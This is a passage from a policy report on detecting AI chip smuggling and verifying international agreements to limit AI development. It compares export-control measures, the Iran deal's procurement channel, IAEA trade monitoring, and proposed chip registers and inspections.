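Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at the same hearing that BIS had only 11 export control officers checking end users abroad. If each made two visits a week, they would make about 1,100 a year across all controlled goods. Visiting once for each of the 463 small orders that make up 100,000 chips would take about two-fifths of that total. The German office that licensed H+H's exports was similarly overloaded.

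The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in the 2026 fiscal year, nearly two-thirds more than the figure Peters gave, and IAPS urged Congress to approve it. Peters said more money would bring more agents, analysts and officers abroad. He also wanted higher fines, starting at perhaps four times the value of an illegal sale. At the resale prices Epoch AI reports, a smuggler's profit is at most 50 to 100 per cent of what the servers cost. A fine of four times that cost would cancel the expected profit if the chance of paying it exceeded 12.5 to 25 per cent. Such fines could deter a company with assets to lose, but they would do little to deter a front company that can close overnight, where prison is the more serious threat to the people who run it.

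### Privacy, cost and other chipmakers

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chip contained location tracking and a remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claims. Lawful customers elsewhere may share some of this worry. A timed reply reveals only a chip's approximate location, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how heavily the chips are used, which a competitor or a foreign government might find useful. Customers would more readily accept a design that sends only the location.

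The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers from government surveillance but lets the company that made the sale decide whether to report. Nobody could use the system to switch off a diverted chip. Next year Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to confirm a licence before connecting. That would be much more effective against smuggling, but it would also give foreign buyers much stronger grounds to distrust American chips.

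IAPS estimated that a software system for timing checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommended combining it with a central register of chips. Following up on the results would cost far more. If 1 per cent of a million registered chips failed to respond at any given time, someone would have to account for 10,000 of them.

Nvidia and its rival AMD say that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). British officials heard a similar argument about inverters in 1978, and it was strong then because several countries made them. It is weaker for the best AI chips, and weaker still as an objection to tracking them, because a ban on sales already gives Chinese companies most of the reason they need to build their own.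 Tracking could lose sellers some lawful customers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf, who might choose Chinese chips to avoid being watched, but few are likely to do so while those chips remain clearly worse.

### Large orders and small ones

The table ranks the measures from 1 (most useful) to 6 (least useful). Nobody has measured how often any of them works against chip smugglers, so the ranking is a judgement based on the cases.

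| Measure | A few very large orders | Many small orders | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random site checks with live tests | 1 | 6 | Advance warning, refusal of access |
| Rewards for informants | 2 | 5 | No fine to share, fear of reprisal |
| Location verification | 3 | 1 | Stolen keys, chips kept offline |
| Customer checks and supplier reports | 4 | 3 | Insiders, hidden owners |
| Bank reports | 5 | 2 | Complicit banks, payments through the stated country |
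| Undercover sales | 6 | 4 | Slow, and the buyer has to choose the wrong seller |

A large buyer has few sites, so inspectors can justify flying to each one and testing for several days. Checks that depend on records are much less useful against such a buyer, because it has the staff and money to extract cryptographic keys, own a reputable front company and pay through a cooperative bank. Customer checks rank only fourth because in the largest alleged scheme the deception came from inside the seller.

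Checks on small orders need to be easy to repeat, because 11 officers cannot visit every small reseller. Software can time the replies of a million chips and compare a million payments. Buyers of a few servers at a time are also less likely to have the skill to steal the chips' keys. But location verification will lose this advantage if it remains limited to neoclouds, because a smuggler who buys 27 servers through a reseller would never have to install it.

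## Detecting a state that buys in breach of an agreement

A government that secretly buys chips to build large AI systems, after promising not to build them, has advantages that no private smuggler has. Its customs officers can let the chips in and leave them out of the trade statistics. Its intelligence service can run the front companies and extract the keys used for location verification. It may not need to buy anything abroad, because it can quietly take over chips that its own cloud companies bought lawfully.

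Other governments would also gain from an agreement. American investigators can't inspect a data centre in China today, and buying smuggled chips there is legal. An agreement could oblige its members to declare their chips, admit inspectors and share what they learn. It could also make a breach easier to prove, because an inspector would only have to show that a chip was missing from a declaration, whereas a prosecutor has to show what a buyer or seller knew.

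### The Iran deal's purchasing channel

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep a limited enrichment programme. Iran might still need foreign equipment for it, so the UN Security Council created a channel for lawful purchases. A government whose companies wanted to sell Iran anything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists had to ask the Council first. The same applied to unlisted goods if the government judged that they could help Iran enrich uranium in breach of the deal.

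Under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), the seller's government submitted a proposal naming the exporter, the importer, the end user and the place of use. An Iranian authority signed the end-use certificate. For goods meant for the nuclear programme, the signatory was Iran's atomic energy organisation, and the IAEA received a copy of the proposal. The seller's government also needed a right to check how Iran used the goods, though it had to agree the details with Iran.

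A working group of Iran, the six powers that had negotiated with it and the European Union then reviewed the proposal. Members had 20 working days to approve the sale, reject it or ask for ten more. If anyone objected, any two members could refer the case within five days to the Joint Commission, which supervised the deal and had another ten days to decide by consensus. The slowest route took about nine weeks, after which the Security Council made the final decision.

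Governments submitted only six proposals in the first year. According to a report to the UN Security Council (2017), they had submitted 16 by June 2017: the Council had approved ten and was still considering four, and the proposing states had withdrawn two. Two of the newer proposals were for goods that would go to Iran only temporarily, for display at an exhibition, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*.

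The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The working group reviewed no new proposals in the second half of 2019 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 4 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator*, 2019), and it received none in the months after June 2022 (report to the UN Security Council, 2022). By May 2025 the group had still met 99 times, fifty of them since December 2019, and had nothing under review (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, 2025).

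Such a channel makes a secret purchase easier to prove. Listed goods could lawfully be sold to Iran only if the UN Security Council approved each sale in advance (report to the UN Security Council, 2016). A pressure transducer that reached Iran without approval was therefore a breach, whatever its intended use, and an inspector could check it against a very short list of approved sales. In the 1990s, by contrast, Iran could answer that Sharif University wanted its equipment for teaching.

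The channel alone did not reveal any secret purchases. In January 2017 the UN's political chief, Jeffrey Feltman, said the UN had received no reports of nuclear-related sales in breach of the resolution and knew of none from open sources (UN News, *At Security Council, top UN political official outlines status of resolution*, 2017). After only a year, this was weak evidence that there had been none, since Iran's purchases from Khan had stayed hidden for about 15 years. Later, after American sanctions had given lawful sellers a reason to stay away, an empty channel could mean either that Iran was buying nothing or that it was buying elsewhere.

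Case-by-case review was also practical because diplomats had only 16 proposals to consider. They took weeks over each, and could not do the same for millions of AI chips a year.

### Trade information at the IAEA

The IAEA can compare what a state buys, or tries to buy, with what it has declared. A mismatch, such as Iran's reported inquiry for 100,000 ring magnets, gives the agency a reason to ask for an explanation or a visit, though it doesn't prove a breach.

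The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, requires states that join it to report exports of equipment made especially for nuclear use and to confirm imports if the IAEA asks. It does not require them to report dual-use goods such as vacuum pumps, so for those the IAEA depends largely on what governments and companies volunteer. After the Khan network came to light, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade and asked companies, through their governments, to pass on suspicious inquiries.

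A refused inquiry may be the only sign of a secret attempt to buy, because a failed purchase leaves no customs record. But the company may not want to disclose that a weapons programme approached it as a possible supplier, and a government may withhold a report to protect a source or avoid embarrassing an ally.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that governments also give the IAEA satellite images and documents from their intelligence services. In the early 1990s, after North Korea gave an inconsistent account of its past plutonium production, such intelligence led the IAEA to demand a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

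### A register of AI chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. Their draft agreement would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could monitor.

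Each member would have 120 days to find these chips and send an international technical body a register of their types, locations and serial numbers. The member would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so an owner could not write off working chips as scrap. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

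The draft also recommends that governments monitor smugglers, informal resellers and repair shops, because 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably already reached China illegally. It rates this monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors looking for groups of up to 10,000 chips, but does not count it as useful for finding groups of 100,000. Repair shops seem a sensible place to look because Nvidia does not service smuggled products, though a government could train its own technicians.

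The plan assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that even a classified government project bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so that several years of sales records would expose it. In the Supermicro case, the sales records allegedly led to a company in Southeast Asia that had passed the servers on. Chinese chipmakers' records would be in China, where the government could order companies to change them.

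Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might deliberately undermine the search for chips on its own territory. Other members would then have to rely on intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. The draft agreement gives inspectors access within 24 hours and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But an executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

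### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

In an earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They note that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips. Better methods of distributed training may also let several small data centres do the work of a large one. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

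Owners would register their chips and report each sale. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips in each declared data centre, and cameras would show whether any left between visits. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and that some might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Both could be true if governments feared advanced AI but feared a rival's AI more.

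Their main practical doubt concerns the millions of chips that already exist, for which they know of no central record. They expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because, from a distance, AI chips look much like other computers. They thought searches might find secret data centres with more than about 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. Neither figure comes from a test in which one side hid a data centre and the other looked for it.

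Financial records are another way to detect covert purchases, and the 2025 draft would let authorities examine those of chip distributors. At the price in the Earthmade case, 300,000 chips would cost about $10.6 billion. A company would struggle to explain spending that much, but a large country could spread it over several years of its defence budget. If it bought the chips from traders at home, it could pay in its own currency, and foreign banks would see only the traders' payments abroad.

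### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The most recent of these proposals, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concerns bans on research rather than purchases, but a secret laboratory would need chips too. It lists eight measures against covert projects in order of priority:

1. whistleblowers
2. intelligence on known high-risk organisations and people
3. intelligence to find unknown ones
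4. interviews with researchers and officials
5. international search warrants and inspections
6. public orders from leaders to comply
7. lie detection
8. sting operations

The order is an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, but it fits the nuclear record well, since informants and exiles exposed far more than licensing offices did. Stings come last, although one caught Euromac. British and American officers ran that sting together on friendly territory, and few governments would let foreign agents run one in their own country.

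People who expose a government need different incentives from those who report a company. Scher cites an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 by giving them a share of the penalties. An official who exposes a secret state project can't count on a share of any fine and may go to prison, so asylum for the official's whole family would probably matter more than money.

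The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This might be better than requiring approval from a council on which the suspected country has a veto, but that country would still have to let the inspectors in.

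Scher leaves the task of locating chips to other work and calls secret data centres the hardest problem. Researchers used less computing capacity than a single server of eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server. AI systems may also come to do most AI research, in which case a secret project would need fewer researchers and there would be fewer people who might report it.

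### Chips acquired before the agreement

Suppose a state holds 300,000 unregistered H100-equivalents when an agreement begins and does not declare them with its other chips. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025, although there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has such a stock.

The table shows some ways to divide them. The training times and the chances of finding a site come from Scher and colleagues. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

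| Chips per site | Sites | Power per site | Time for one site to exceed the training limit | Finding a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 30 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.07 MW | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |

If the state split the chips among 300 sites, each site would be much harder to spot from a satellite, but any one of them could still exceed the agreement's training limit in less than two weeks. The state could also leave the chips switched off in a warehouse, where they would use no power, until it decided to abandon the agreement.

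Most of the checks designed to catch smugglers would not help. The state has already paid for the chips and brought them in, so customs officers and banks have no new transaction to notice. Monitoring factories would catch only new chips. Even thousands of random checks of the register would find none of the 300,000 chips, because an inspector can't pick a chip that was never on the list.

Inspectors could instead add up all the chips that manufacturers had sold and subtract those that owners had registered or destroyed. But 300,000 chips is only about 1.4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Errors in old sales records, or in counts of scrapped chips, could easily be that large.

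Estimates of chip smuggling are too wide to show whether a government has declared all its smuggled chips. If 700,000 had reached the country, the government could declare 400,000 and hide the rest, and its declaration would still fall within Epoch AI's range. It might even look honest for admitting to so many.

People would be a greater threat to secrecy. If each of the 300 sites needed ten staff who knew its purpose, and each of those staff had a one in a thousand chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one would tell that year would be about 95 per cent. These numbers are guesses, and many of the staff might think they worked in an ordinary government data centre, much as SCOPE's staff believed they were making parts for the oil industry. A warehouse of idle chips would need only a few guards, so fewer people could reveal it.

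Purchases made after the agreement began would probably matter less than the chips a state already had, provided inspectors could monitor the factories. A state that still diverted 10,000 new chips a year would need 30 years to match the 300,000 it started with. At CNAS's rough failure rate of 5 per cent a year, about 232,000 of those original chips would still work after five years of heavy use. They might also stay competitive for longer than chips do now, because the draft agreement could restrict research into better ones.

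Nuclear inspectors have had trouble reconstructing the past even with good access, as in Iraq before Hussein Kamel fled. In Iran, the IAEA once monitored the production of centrifuge parts. Iran later had the monitoring equipment removed, and by 2024 the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 16 December 2024 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2024). The agency could still count the machines in declared plants, but it could not be sure how many Iran had stored elsewhere. New cameras would not have resolved this, because they would have recorded only new production. Nobody has ever kept a continuous record of most AI chips.

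The 120 days allowed for the first register could make this worse by giving a government time to move chips. Under the draft, inspectors would be at the biggest data centres from the first day and would reach smaller ones over the following months. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged start creates more opportunities to hide chips. They want governments to start tracking chips now, before any negotiation, and to be monitoring groups of more than 1,000 chips by the time an agreement takes effect.

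They also suggest that governments buy chips from owners who come forward. An amnesty would help too, because companies holding smuggled servers may fear American sanctions if they admit it. Such offers could bring in many privately owned chips and narrow the range of uncertainty, but they would not persuade a government that was hiding its own chips.

Nvidia and the server builders could preserve their serial numbers and delivery records at little cost, with copies in several countries so that no single government could alter them all. Foreign inspectors would have no comparable records of their own for chips made in China, so they would have to start from the Chinese government's figures and check them against evidence of past production from the factories' records, equipment and imported materials.
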